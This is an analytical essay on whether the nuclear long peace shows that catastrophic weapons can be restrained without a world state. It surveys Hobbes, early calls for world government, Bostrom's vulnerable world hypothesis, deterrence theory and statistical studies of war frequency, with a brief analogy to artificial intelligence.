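# The nuclear long peace as evidence that catastrophic weapons can be restrained without a world state

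## The argument from nuclear peace against the need for a world state

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Over the same period, the great powers, meaning the few states with the most military strength, have fought no full-scale war with one another. Historians call this the long peace. Nuclear non-use and the long peace have both lasted more than eighty years without a world state, meaning a single authority over all states with the final say in their disputes and enough force to impose its decisions. Specialists in international relations call the lack of any authority above states anarchy, a term they use even when the world is peaceful and orderly.

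Many of the people who thought hardest about the bomb in its first years did not expect this peace. They held that sovereign states will sooner or later fight with whatever weapons they have, so a world government must control any weapon able to destroy civilisation. This is a version of the Leviathan argument, named after Thomas Hobbes's book, that only a common sovereign can keep dangerous powers in check. The nuclear record looks like a counterexample, and people have lately cited it in arguments about whether states can control artificial intelligence without a higher authority.

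### Hobbes on people and on kings

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to be safe alone. Two people who want the same thing become enemies, and since each knows this, each has reason to strike first. Even people who would gladly live within modest bounds must expand their power, because a few others enjoy conquest and the modest could not survive for long by defence alone. Promises do not help, since whoever disarms first becomes prey. Hobbes writes that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words." His remedy is for everyone to hand their strength to one ruler or assembly that can punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

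Hobbes recognised, however, that kings live under no common power and their subjects still plough and trade. He writes that sovereigns stand towards each other like gladiators, with forts and garrisons on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, "which is a posture of war". But this posture protects their subjects' industry, so it does not lead to the misery that lone individuals suffer without a common power, and Hobbes does not call for a sovereign above the kings.

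That exemption holds only if wars between sovereigns leave most of the subjects' industry standing. With weapons that can burn down a country's cities in an afternoon, that is no longer true. These weapons also make states more like Hobbes's individuals, since a weak state with a few bombs can do mortal harm to a strong one. Anyone who accepts Hobbes's argument about individuals then has a reason, which Hobbes lacked, to want a Leviathan over states. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had already drawn the comparison in a 1917 article, which the study *Bertrand Russell* discusses. He wrote that absolute national sovereignty leaves all external affairs to force, and that this is simply Hobbes's war of all against all.

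Two further passages in Hobbes complicate any use of the nuclear record against him. In one, he defines war as the whole period in which the will to fight is known, just as foul weather is more than a shower or two. In the other, he describes people who are merely too frightened to fight as living in "only a Cessation of Armes". By that standard the Cold War was a war from beginning to end, so eighty years without shooting between Washington and Moscow do not refute his claim. They count only against a prediction that the shooting will come, which he did not make about kings.

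The other passage supports Hobbes's opponents. In it, Hobbes says that to keep its members safe, an alliance must be large enough that the enemy's odds do not look good enough "to move him to attempt". This is very nearly deterrence, which prevents an attack by making the expected harm to the attacker exceed the expected gain, and it requires no sovereign. Hobbes thought it too fragile to rely on among small groups, where a small addition to one side decides the contest.

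### The forecasts of 1945 and after

Russell (1945) was partway through *The Atomic Bomb*, an article on atomic physics, when he learned of the second bomb, on Nagasaki. He turned from physics to politics, writing that "Either war or civilization must end". To end war, he wanted an international authority with the sole power to make the bombs, control of all uranium, and armed forces strong enough to guard both. He also thought the idea Utopian, because America and Russia would each insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other. His fallback was for the United States to use its temporary monopoly to force disarmament on everyone else, accepting that this would take one or two short wars. Failing that, he hoped a single power would come out of the next world war strong enough to rule. Russell foresaw the standoff quite accurately, but he did not consider that it might last.

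Albert Einstein took much the same line that autumn in *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper reprint of an article in the *Atlantic Monthly*. (The broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the piece, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*.) Einstein held that the bomb had only made an old problem more urgent: "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, wars are inevitable." He thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, but he expected civilisation to survive. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to commit all their military strength to a world government. The Soviet Union, as the one without the bomb, would write the first draft of its constitution. Smaller nations could join or stay out. The new government could intervene inside countries where a minority oppressed a majority. Einstein feared that it might turn tyrannical, but he feared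 another war more, and he thought that without an agreement world government would come anyway, when one power defeated the rest.

In a private letter that November, Einstein (1945) complained that his fellow physicists favoured international control but shied away from its conclusion, a world government that alone held military power. He saw "an either–or in this matter". He also remarked that fear of nuclear war both deters states and pushes them towards preventive attack, a problem that later theorists would spend decades on. Others shared his doubts about the new United Nations. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* objected that the organisation's authority rested on a coalition of great powers which had exempted themselves from its laws, so giving it the bomb would provide little safety.

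The political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in the University of Chicago Magazine's *The nuclear gamble*, describes a "brief but vigorous" social movement for world government after the war. Russell stayed with the cause longer than most. In 1952, as the BRS Quarterly quotes him, he still held that "only one thing can make world peace secure", a world government with a monopoly on serious weapons. He repeated the claim in the title of a 1958 speech, *Only World Government Can Prevent the War Nobody Can Win*.

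Einstein's forecast of war is hard to test because he expressly declined to say when it would come, and no number of years without war can refute an undated forecast. Russell did set a date. In *Der Weg zum Weltstaat* ("The Road to the World-State"), he gave three possibilities for the end of the twentieth century: humanity would be extinct, a remnant would have fallen back into barbarism, or one government would hold the most important weapons. None of them came about. UnHerd (2021) discusses a 1950 essay with the same three-way forecast, and among its guesses at why the forecast failed are that nobody wants a war of mutual destruction and that Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly judged a 1983 warning of American missiles to be false. If the first guess is right, Russell misunderstood how states behave, but if the second is right, he may have understood the danger well enough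 and been wrong only because the world was lucky.

### A name for the peace

By the 1980s, the absence of the expected war needed explaining. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called it the "long peace" in a 1986 article in the journal *International Security*. International Policy Digest quotes his description of the Cold War as "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" of the century, one that compared well with the longest in modern history. According to E-International Relations, Gaddis himself questioned whether "peace" was the right word for years so full of limited wars, revolutions and civil violence. He meant only that the system of great powers had stayed stable. That period has roughly doubled since he wrote. The political scientist Graham Allison told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) that the eightieth anniversary of Japan's surrender would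 mark the longest such peace in modern history.

Writers often conflate the long peace with nuclear non-use, but either could end while the other continued. A long war between two great powers, fought only with conventional arms, would end the long peace but not non-use. If a nuclear state dropped one bomb on a small non-nuclear country, the long peace might well continue even though non-use had ended. The two also call for different explanations. Fear of retaliation may explain why nuclear rivals avoid war with each other, but it less easily explains why a nuclear state would hold back against an enemy that cannot retaliate. Moral revulsion against the bomb could explain non-use, but it gives great powers no reason to avoid conventional war.

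In Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015), Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, divides explanations of the long peace into two kinds. A "coercive peace" rests on fear of escalation, which is roughly Gaddis's view. A "normative peace" rests on a growing rejection of violence, as the psychologist Steven Pinker maintains. Freedman thinks a normative peace needs a coercive one as a backstop. He also makes the most important point against Einstein's either–or, which is that if the only alternative to complete disarmament had been complete disaster, "we have no right still to be around".

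### The argument in four premises

Put as strongly as its defenders could wish, the case against needing a world state runs as follows.

1. The peace is real and unusual.
2. Restraint, and not luck, produced it.
3. No sovereign supplied the restraint.
4. AI is like nuclear weapons in the respects that matter.

Therefore states can restrain dangerous AI without a world state.

The first premise is mostly a matter for the statistics of war, because great powers have gone decades without fighting before, and the question is whether eighty years is longer than chance would allow. The non-use of nuclear weapons is easier to establish, since a nuclear attack in war would be hard to miss. It is also unusual in military history. The journalist Fareed Zakaria notes in *The quiet collapse of global nuclear stability* (2026) that weapons have rarely sat unused in arsenals.

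The evidence on the second premise is messier. Luck here means the part of a good outcome that depended on things nobody controlled or planned. Theory can help determine whether rational states should have held back. Archives of crises and accidents help show how close they came to failing, and researchers have tried to estimate the yearly risk. Records of decisions, together with surveys, may show whether leaders and publics thought the bomb unusable or merely inconvenient. A defender of the argument can accept that luck played some part alongside restraint, but the larger that part, the weaker the record is as a guide to the future. Freedman himself warned in Engelsberg Ideas that the combination of safeguards and common sense that has worked so far may not last another seventy years, and Monteiro, in the University of Chicago Magazine, calls the whole arrangement a gamble that has paid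 off up to now.

The third premise is open to dispute, even though there was no world government. Zakaria credits treaties along with habits and doctrines, which raises the question of who enforced the treaties. Some scholars credit American dominance, which would mean that the United States acted to some extent as a sovereign. *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth* (Mueller, 2020) rejects that reading, arguing that aversion to war kept the peace and that international anarchy could well be desirable. Settling the question requires examining treaties and institutions, and who could punish violators. The bans on biological and chemical weapons offer a second case for comparison.

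Even if all three premises hold, they show only that states without a common ruler restrained one catastrophic weapon for eighty years. That is enough to refute the claim that such states can never do so. Extending the conclusion to AI requires the fourth premise, which nuclear history alone cannot establish because it also depends on facts about AI.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed recent case for global control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he grants that nuclear catastrophe did not happen. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (harmful or mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

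Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals on their territory from doing what nearly everyone abhors. States also cannot reliably solve coordination problems with one another when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom's "anarchy" is a matter of degree, and it covers the lack of control over individuals as well as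 over states.

Two of his thought experiments bear on the nuclear record. In "easy nukes", physics is different and anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No treaty between governments would save cities in that world. In "safe first strike", bombs are still hard to make, but submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so neither superpower can count on having forces left to retaliate with after a surprise attack. The side that strikes first survives more or less unharmed, or believes it will, so mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted. In the real world, bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and by the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike. Statesmen did not make fissile material scarce, so on this account some of what looks like restraint was due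 to physics.

Bostrom also reads the Cold War as a failure. Everyone accepted that the danger was real, and both sides would have been safer and richer with few or no nuclear weapons, yet after decades of effort they still had thousands. If states could not solve so obvious a problem, he sees little reason to trust them with a harder one. Freedman's side would reply that states solved the problem that mattered, which was avoiding nuclear war.

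It is hard to see how the long peace could refute the hypothesis that the urn contains some black technology, since the hypothesis could be true even if nuclear weapons are grey. The absence of disaster so far doesn't support the hypothesis either. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also asks for less than Einstein did. The world would need an institution able to settle the gravest disputes between states, but as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower would be enough. He concedes that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because no rival would be left to demonstrate a better way.

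Bostrom lists AI among the possible sources of a "safe first strike". He also describes a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or give up the lead to somebody more reckless. The competitors answer to no common authority, as in 1945, and the nuclear age is the best-known case of rivals in that position holding back. This makes it an appealing model, and some strategists now propose to deter such a race by threatening sabotage. But the threat of nuclear retaliation works by influencing a leader's decision whether to attack, and the developer in Bostrom's race intends no attack. The harm would come from a system its makers believed, or hoped, was safe enough, so a threat to punish them afterwards would be a much weaker deterrent.

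## What deterrence theory predicts and what it assumes

Deterrence theory tries to explain how hostile states with no ruler above them could avoid war with each other for decades. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) starts roughly where Hobbes does, with states that must look after their own security because nobody else will. He distinguishes two ways to discourage an attack. Defence makes the attack hard to carry out, as France hoped its Maginot Line of frontier forts would do. Deterrence relies on the threat of punishment afterwards, so a purely deterrent force may leave the attack quite easy and cannot protect anyone once a war begins.

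### From vulnerable cities to a standoff

Having the bomb does not by itself produce a standoff, as Bostrom's "safe first strike" world shows. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether the fear of surprise attack could reinforce itself even between two perfectly rational players. A small chance that one side will attack would give the other a reason to attack first, which would give the first side a stronger reason to attack, and so on.

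A second-strike capability reduces the incentive to strike first. It means having nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate, for instance from submarines that the enemy cannot find. An attacker would still lose its own cities, and a state whose radar shows something odd can wait without losing its ability to retaliate. When both rivals have such forces, each can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

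MAD requires both sides' populations to be vulnerable and their weapons to be safe from attack, which is contrary to ordinary military thinking. A missile accurate enough to destroy the enemy's silos makes war more likely. Defending one's own cities against missiles may do so too, which is why the superpowers later limited missile defences by treaty.

Waltz also thinks deterrence removes an old motive for war, because a state that can deter attack does not need to conquer its neighbours as a buffer. People defending their own territory will usually care more about it than the invader does, and the invader knows this. The damage leaders expect from a nuclear war also makes them careful. Waltz contrasts nuclear crises with the Crimean War, which Britain and France blundered into in 1853 and 1854 with little information because they expected an easy victory.

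By the late 1950s many people believed that the standoff already existed and would last without further effort. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the physicist Patrick Blackett on the common opinion that strategic air power had abolished global war. Wohlstetter disagreed, and thought that protecting a retaliatory force from attack would take continuous and costly effort.

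Even if a state's forces are safe, carrying out its threat would be mad. Retaliation saves nobody once the enemy's missiles have landed, and retaliating over a smaller provocation invites the destruction of one's own country. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, points out that such threats are inherently implausible. This may not matter much for an attack on the homeland, because the attacker would be staking its existence on the victim staying rational enough not to retaliate. But Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt that an American president would give up New York over West Berlin, so the theory needs some other reason for them to hold back.

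### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling (1980), in a reprint of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains how a nuclear threat can be credible even if nobody believes a president would choose to destroy the country. A state can threaten that if its rival goes ahead, war may follow, and that even the state making the threat cannot be sure whether it will. A false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre might start it. The rival only has to believe that nobody is fully in control when two nuclear powers start shooting at each other.

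Schelling illustrates this with a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver can floor the accelerator, putting both of them at risk of a fatal crash until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver has to actually speed up, not just announce a higher risk, and a state has to do something comparable, such as putting troops in the way. Schelling describes the American forces in Europe as a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily odds of general war rise as the enemy moves from wire to wire.

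The algebra is short. Suppose a challenger would gain 10 from successfully grabbing some territory and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio matters, and staying at home is worth 0. If the challenge leads to nuclear war with probability r, its expected value is

10 × (1 − r) − 1,000 × r

This is positive only when r is below 10/1,010, or about 0.99 per cent. Schelling gives the general threshold as 1/(1 + X), where X is the loss divided by the gain, here 100. So a risk of about 1 per cent is enough to make the challenge a bad bet, even if the defender would never choose war. If the prize is worth 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent.

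The defender would be unwise to threaten much more than the minimum. Suppose the defender also values the territory at 10 and would also lose 1,000 in a war, and that one challenger in ten will press on regardless, through misjudgement or because the warning never arrived. A threat of certain war then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −91, which is far worse than giving the territory away. A threat that carries a 1 per cent risk of war has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 8. If the risk is above 9 per cent, the defender would do better to give the territory away than to make the threat.

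If such threats always worked, and worked at once, hardly anyone would run the risk. But some challengers do press on. There is also a danger before the other side has had time to comply, because the driver must already be speeding for the hitchhiker to believe the threat. Ten independent crises that each carry a 1 per cent chance of war carry a combined chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. After 69 of them, war would be more likely than not. (The 1 per cent comes from invented payoffs, and nobody has measured it.)

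Schelling's account of deterrence undermines the second premise of the argument from nuclear peace, that restraint, and not luck, kept the peace. On his account, deterrence works by creating a risk that nobody controls. If a challenger backs off because of that risk, deterrence has worked, but if no accident happens in the meantime, everybody has also been lucky. Historians can therefore show that fear of the bomb made leaders cautious without ruling out luck, and can uncover a dangerous accident without showing that deterrence failed.

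Schelling adds that surviving such a crisis should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that crises are harmless and that each carries a 1 per cent risk of war, ten crises without a war should raise the probability they give to "harmless" to only about 52.5 per cent.

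### When the fighting itself creates the risk

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (*International Organization*, 2025), Peter Schram models the risk of nuclear war as depending on how long a conventional war lasts. A defender first chooses how heavily to arm, which fixes its chance p of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way. Neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over the prize in dispute, but once they are fighting, the war may turn nuclear at a rate n or end conventionally at a rate α/(p(1 − p)), where α is a constant. The conventional rate is lowest when the two sides are evenly matched, so even wars tend to last longer and have more time to turn nuclear. With α = 1 and n = 0.04, for example, an even war has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one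 side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the chance of a nuclear exchange is a little over a third of that.

In the model, raising n, the nuclear risk, makes war rarer, but partly because some defenders give in. Deterrence works only if the challenger thinks war isn't worth it and the defender is willing to fight. A higher nuclear risk discourages the challenger, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight. When both sides care a great deal about the prize, as they did about West Germany, the defender is still willing to fight, and the nuclear risk lets it deter with a smaller army. When both care only moderately, the defender needs a larger army before it will fight at all, and it may decide to let the challenger have the prize.

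Schram also finds that states may use more force in the wars they do fight, because a quick victory leaves less time for accidents. He suggests this is one reason the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 in about eight days, when earlier theory would have predicted caution. This result assumes that longer wars are more dangerous. He acknowledges that a massive opening attack might also raise the risk, and leaves that possibility to future research. The model also does not cover the Cuban missile crisis, in which the nuclear risk arose without a conventional war.

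### The stability-instability paradox

MAD may make states feel too safe. Trager (2024) describes the usual form of this worry, the stability-instability paradox, in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. If two rivals make nuclear war less likely, for example by building secure second-strike forces, they will feel safer fighting conventional wars and will fight more of them. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart stated the idea clearly in 1956, though scholars usually credit a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Avey (2023) points out in *Just Like Yesterday?* that Snyder thought a stable balance might make states less inhibited about starting a conventional war and even about limited nuclear strikes, so the paradox could threaten both the long peace and nuclear non-use. Snyder was less sure of the paradox than his followers, and according to Arms Control Wonk (2010),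 he added that "one could argue precisely the opposite."

The stability-instability paradox requires leaders to believe that a conventional war will stay conventional, while Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" requires them to doubt it. Each may be right about different wars, depending on how much doubt there is, but nobody can measure that doubt beforehand. This makes the two ideas hard to test together, because a quiet border seems to support Schelling's idea and a border war seems to support the paradox.

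The 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan shows how hard it is to tell whether nuclear weapons embolden states or deter them. Pakistan sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, and the political scientist Mark Bell argues that Pakistan's nuclear posture had emboldened it. William d'Ambruoso, in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, notes that the soldiers came in limited numbers and unmarked uniforms, which suggests to him that India's conventional and nuclear forces deterred something bolder. Pakistan's nuclear posture could have encouraged the incursion while India's forces kept it limited.

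Park's *Nuclear Opportunism* extends the paradox to the wars of 2025 in which one side had no nuclear weapons, as in Ukraine and Iran. Park argues that the nuclear balance among the outside powers puts a "strategic ceiling" over such a war, which prevents a global war but leaves room for a long and brutal conventional one. If so, countries outside the long peace bear some of the harm that comes with it.

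### Whether more bombs mean more peace

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book that shares its title with the 1981 paper, Waltz and Sagan debate what happens as more states acquire the bomb. Waltz thinks that more nuclear states may be better, provided the weapons spread slowly. He thinks leaders can be deterred without subtle reasoning, as long as they are sensitive to the harm they would suffer, which is obvious. If fighting broke out, he would expect a few well-placed warheads to de-escalate it quickly. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* describes the result as a world of safety nets beneath safety nets.

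The political scientist Scott Sagan, in the chapter *More Will Be Worse*, replies that military organisations handle the weapons and have their own routines, rivalries and narrow goals. He names three requirements for stable deterrence: a state that already has the bomb must not attack a rival that is still building one, both sides' forces must be able to survive a first strike, and nobody must set off a weapon by accident or without authority.

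Sagan expects armed forces to do badly on all three unless civilians watch them closely. For instance, officers tend to favour offensive plans because these let them act on their own timetable, and they leave the aftermath to politicians, which makes a preventive attack look more attractive than it should. He looks first at the United States because its professional military and strong civilian control make it a hard case for his theory. Any trouble he finds there is likely to be worse elsewhere. Waltz answers that a preventive attack makes little sense even to a ruthless government. Unless the attack is devastating, the attacker must repeat it or occupy the country, and once the victim might have a few bombs, a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker.

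Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz a completely unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz every time. This asymmetry is a good reason for caution, but it does not show who is right so far. A peaceful year is almost equally likely whether the chance of war is near zero or merely small. Sagan compares the Cold War to a walk across thin ice that two states managed once.

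His demand for accident-proof arsenals also conflicts with the threat that leaves something to chance. Avey explains that removing all danger of inadvertent escalation would undermine mutual deterrence, because leaders could fight a conventional war without fearing that it would escalate. Deterring smaller wars thus depends on arsenals being somewhat unsafe, and nobody knows how unsafe they should be.

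### The nuclear revolution and its critics

In the late Cold War, Waltz, Robert Jervis and others took the argument further. They reasoned that if nobody can win a nuclear war, extra weapons, allies and strategic territory no longer add much safety, so rivals can stop competing for them. Arms races should become pointless and crises rare. Scholars call this the theory of the nuclear revolution. Avey reviews four recent books that criticize the theory, all prompted by the fact that the superpowers kept competing much as great powers always had.

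Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the stalemate was never secure. The survivability of nuclear arsenals varied during the Cold War, and improvements in accuracy, sensors, data processing and AI are now eroding it, so states must keep working to maintain their deterrents. Brendan Green uses declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to show that American officials sought an edge over the Soviet Union even in arms talks. In d'Ambruoso's account of Green's case, Carter came to office hoping to rely less on nuclear weapons but felt forced to compete for fear that Moscow would conclude it was ahead. Bell argues that nuclear weapons give states more freedom to pursue their goals, peaceful or not.

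All these critics concede that nuclear weapons have made major war between their owners less likely. Avey doubts that their arguments support this conclusion. If the theory was wrong about arms races, crises and alliances, it may have been right about great-power war only by coincidence. He defends the conclusion by appealing to the fear of inadvertent escalation. That fear can stop rivals from fighting even if it doesn't stop them from competing, and the fragile arsenals the critics describe give leaders more reason to feel it. This defence is plausible, but it supports a much narrower theory, in which peace depends on a real danger of inadvertent escalation.

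D'Ambruoso defends more of the original theory. He observes that many leaders planned to fight and win a nuclear war but none of them started one, and argues that the critics' examples are therefore hard tests that deterrence passed. He grants that crises were more common than the theory predicted, but says that none has spun out of control precisely because everyone was afraid that it would. The fear surely helped, but a 1 per cent risk would also usually produce a run of crises that ended well.

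His best counterexample to the critics is China, which kept a small arsenal for decades without disaster and so showed that a state could opt out of the arms race. China has since begun to expand its arsenal, and Avey cites a 2022 American forecast of about 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. The expansion suggests that China's leaders no longer want to rely on a small arsenal, though it doesn't prove that the small arsenal was unsafe.

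### The conditions the theory needs

Five conditions do most of the work in these arguments.

1. Retaliation must survive a first strike. Otherwise each side has a reason to attack before the other does. Lieber and Press would add that a state can meet this condition and later lose it.
2. The victim must know who attacked, since it cannot punish an unknown enemy. Waltz could take this for granted, because with only two great powers each knows where the danger lies.
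3. Each side must be able to see roughly what the other can do. A secret weapon deters nobody, but Schelling notes that demonstrating a weapon may help the enemy prepare a defence against it.
4. There must be few actors. Two nuclear states form one pair that could miscalculate, while nine form 36. Waltz thinks two great powers safer than several, but he does not think that a slow spread of bombs to smaller states would spoil this, so he would treat a small number of nuclear states as a help and not a necessity.
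5. Technical change must be slow, or at least must not disarm anyone. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships had to fight each other. As Waltz points out, a better missile on one side does not make the other side's missiles useless. He made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence, and a reliable way of finding submarines would be another.

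## What the statistics of war show

Deterrence theory predicts that nuclear-armed rivals will avoid war with each other, and the great powers have done so since 1945. But this may not need a special explanation, because Europe's great powers also avoided war among themselves from 1815 to 1854 and from 1871 to 1914. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who called the first of these periods "a circumstance unparalleled" in the affairs of the world. Buckle published this after the Crimean War had ended that peace. The review warns that people may be making a similar mistake about the long peace by seeing a pattern in noise.

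### What eighty-one quiet years can prove

Suppose great-power wars break out at random, with the same small chance every year, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If the average gap between wars is G years, the chance of getting through T years without one is e^(−T/G). The table applies this formula to the 81 years since 1945. Its last column is for someone who starts out thinking the risk was equally likely to have stayed the same after 1945 or to have fallen to a tenth of its earlier level.

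| Average gap if nothing changed | Chance of 81 quiet years | Resulting probability that the risk fell tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.7% | 97% |
| 40 years | 13% | 86% |
| 93 years | 42% | 69% |
| 161 years | 60% | 61% |

The nineteenth-century spells suggest a gap of roughly 40 years. The two longest gaps are estimates for wars that kill millions, and are explained below. By convention, a result is surprising if its chance is below 5 per cent, so the quiet must last about three times the average gap to be surprising. The 81 years of quiet can therefore rule out only average gaps of 27 years or less.

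If the average gap between wars is 40 years, 81 years of peace is not statistically significant, but it is still evidence, and should raise the probability that the world has become safer from 50 to 86 per cent. For wars on the scale of the Second World War, the same 81 years barely change that probability, because so long a gap would be ordinary even if the world were no safer. Nuclear non-use is just as limited as evidence about the yearly probability of nuclear war.

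### Heavy tails

Wars also differ enormously in size. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths. The Second World War caused 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

In the 1940s the English polymath Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that war sizes follow a power law, in which the chance of a war shrinks slowly as its size grows. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fits such a law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. In the best fit, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare.

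A distribution like this has a heavy tail, so a few very large values can outweigh all the rest. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the real average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of these people would pass many short ones in a row and might well conclude that giants no longer existed.

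*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tests whether the long peace could be due to chance. It uses the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War, a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Large wars (the deadliest quarter, with 26,625 or more battle deaths) began once every 6.2 years up to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated many histories in which nothing changed after 1945, keeping the year each war began but drawing its size at random from the whole list. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the real one. Clauset calculates that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be distinguishable from chance. A 2019 estimate by Clauset puts wars with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War about 161 years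 apart on average, if nothing changed.

This test is demanding because it allows for a quiet stretch arising by chance anywhere in two centuries, but someone who thinks the bomb changed the world has an independent reason to single out the years after 1945. At the rate before 1940, about 10.4 large wars would be expected to begin between 1940 and 2003, and the Poisson probability of five or fewer is a borderline 5 per cent or so. But ten of the nineteen earlier wars began between 1914 and 1939. Before 1914, large wars began about once a decade, and at that rate the probability of five or fewer in 64 years is 39 per cent. The postwar decades therefore look unremarkable by nineteenth-century standards, although they look peaceful compared with the era of the world wars.

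Clauset counts Korea, Vietnam and the Iran–Iraq war among the large wars, so his test is only indirect evidence about peace between great powers. He grants that Europe may have become more peaceful while other regions became less so, which would leave the world total unchanged.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years, including civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The distribution of death tolls has such a heavy tail that its average appears to be infinite, but no death toll can exceed the world's population. After correcting for that limit, they estimate that the true average for major conflicts is about twice the recorded average, because the historical record is too short to include the worst that could happen. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years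 apart on average, so sixty years without one is little evidence that they have become less likely.

They conclude that "present data are not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence". This summarizes their evidence better than their later remark that humanity has been as violent as usual for the last 500 years. With events this rare, they would probably have found no trend even if there was one.

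In a 2025 paper, Clauset and colleagues try to explain how some wars become extremely large, using yearly death tolls from 1946 to 2008. In the civil wars, which supply most of the data, fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but the researchers think that wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation. A model with these swings and more intense fighting reproduces the sizes of interstate wars over two centuries. If this is right, a smaller war can become a world war simply by continuing to escalate, without any special cause. However, the yearly changes for interstate wars come from only 18 conflicts, none of which was a full-scale war between nuclear-armed great powers. Fear of nuclear escalation could strongly restrain such a war without this effect appearing in the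 data.

### Studies that find a turning point

In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) used the same list of 95 wars as Clauset but did find a change. They modelled wars of every size on the list instead of only the largest, which gave them more data, and searched for the year that best divides the record in two. Their best estimate is 1950. Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars after Korea killed a quarter as many people as wars before it.

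The date of the break is uncertain. Hjort told Apollon that it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, and the team's first attempt put it in 1965, according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Nuclear weapons, the United Nations or NATO could explain a break around 1950 equally well, and secure second-strike forces could explain one in 1965. Many of the wars on the list involved no nuclear state, so deterrence cannot be the only reason wars became smaller.

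Other searches give a similar range of answers. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, 2019) found breaks around 1910 and 1950, and possibly others. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports a decline from 1947 onwards, but only after dividing battle deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so much that the division makes almost any record look like progress. The calculation is still right for estimating a random person's risk of dying in battle, but it is less useful for judging whether states have become better at avoiding war.

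The newest estimate, in *Pi-Change* (2026), comes from a statistical method that takes likely dates as an input. Applied to wars of all kinds from 1816 to 2007, it finds breaks in 1913 and 1946, which the paper counts in favour of the long peace. But the researchers had supplied 1914 and 1939 as the likely dates, so a break near each world war is not much of a discovery. (The 1946 break is at least seven years away from the date they supplied.)

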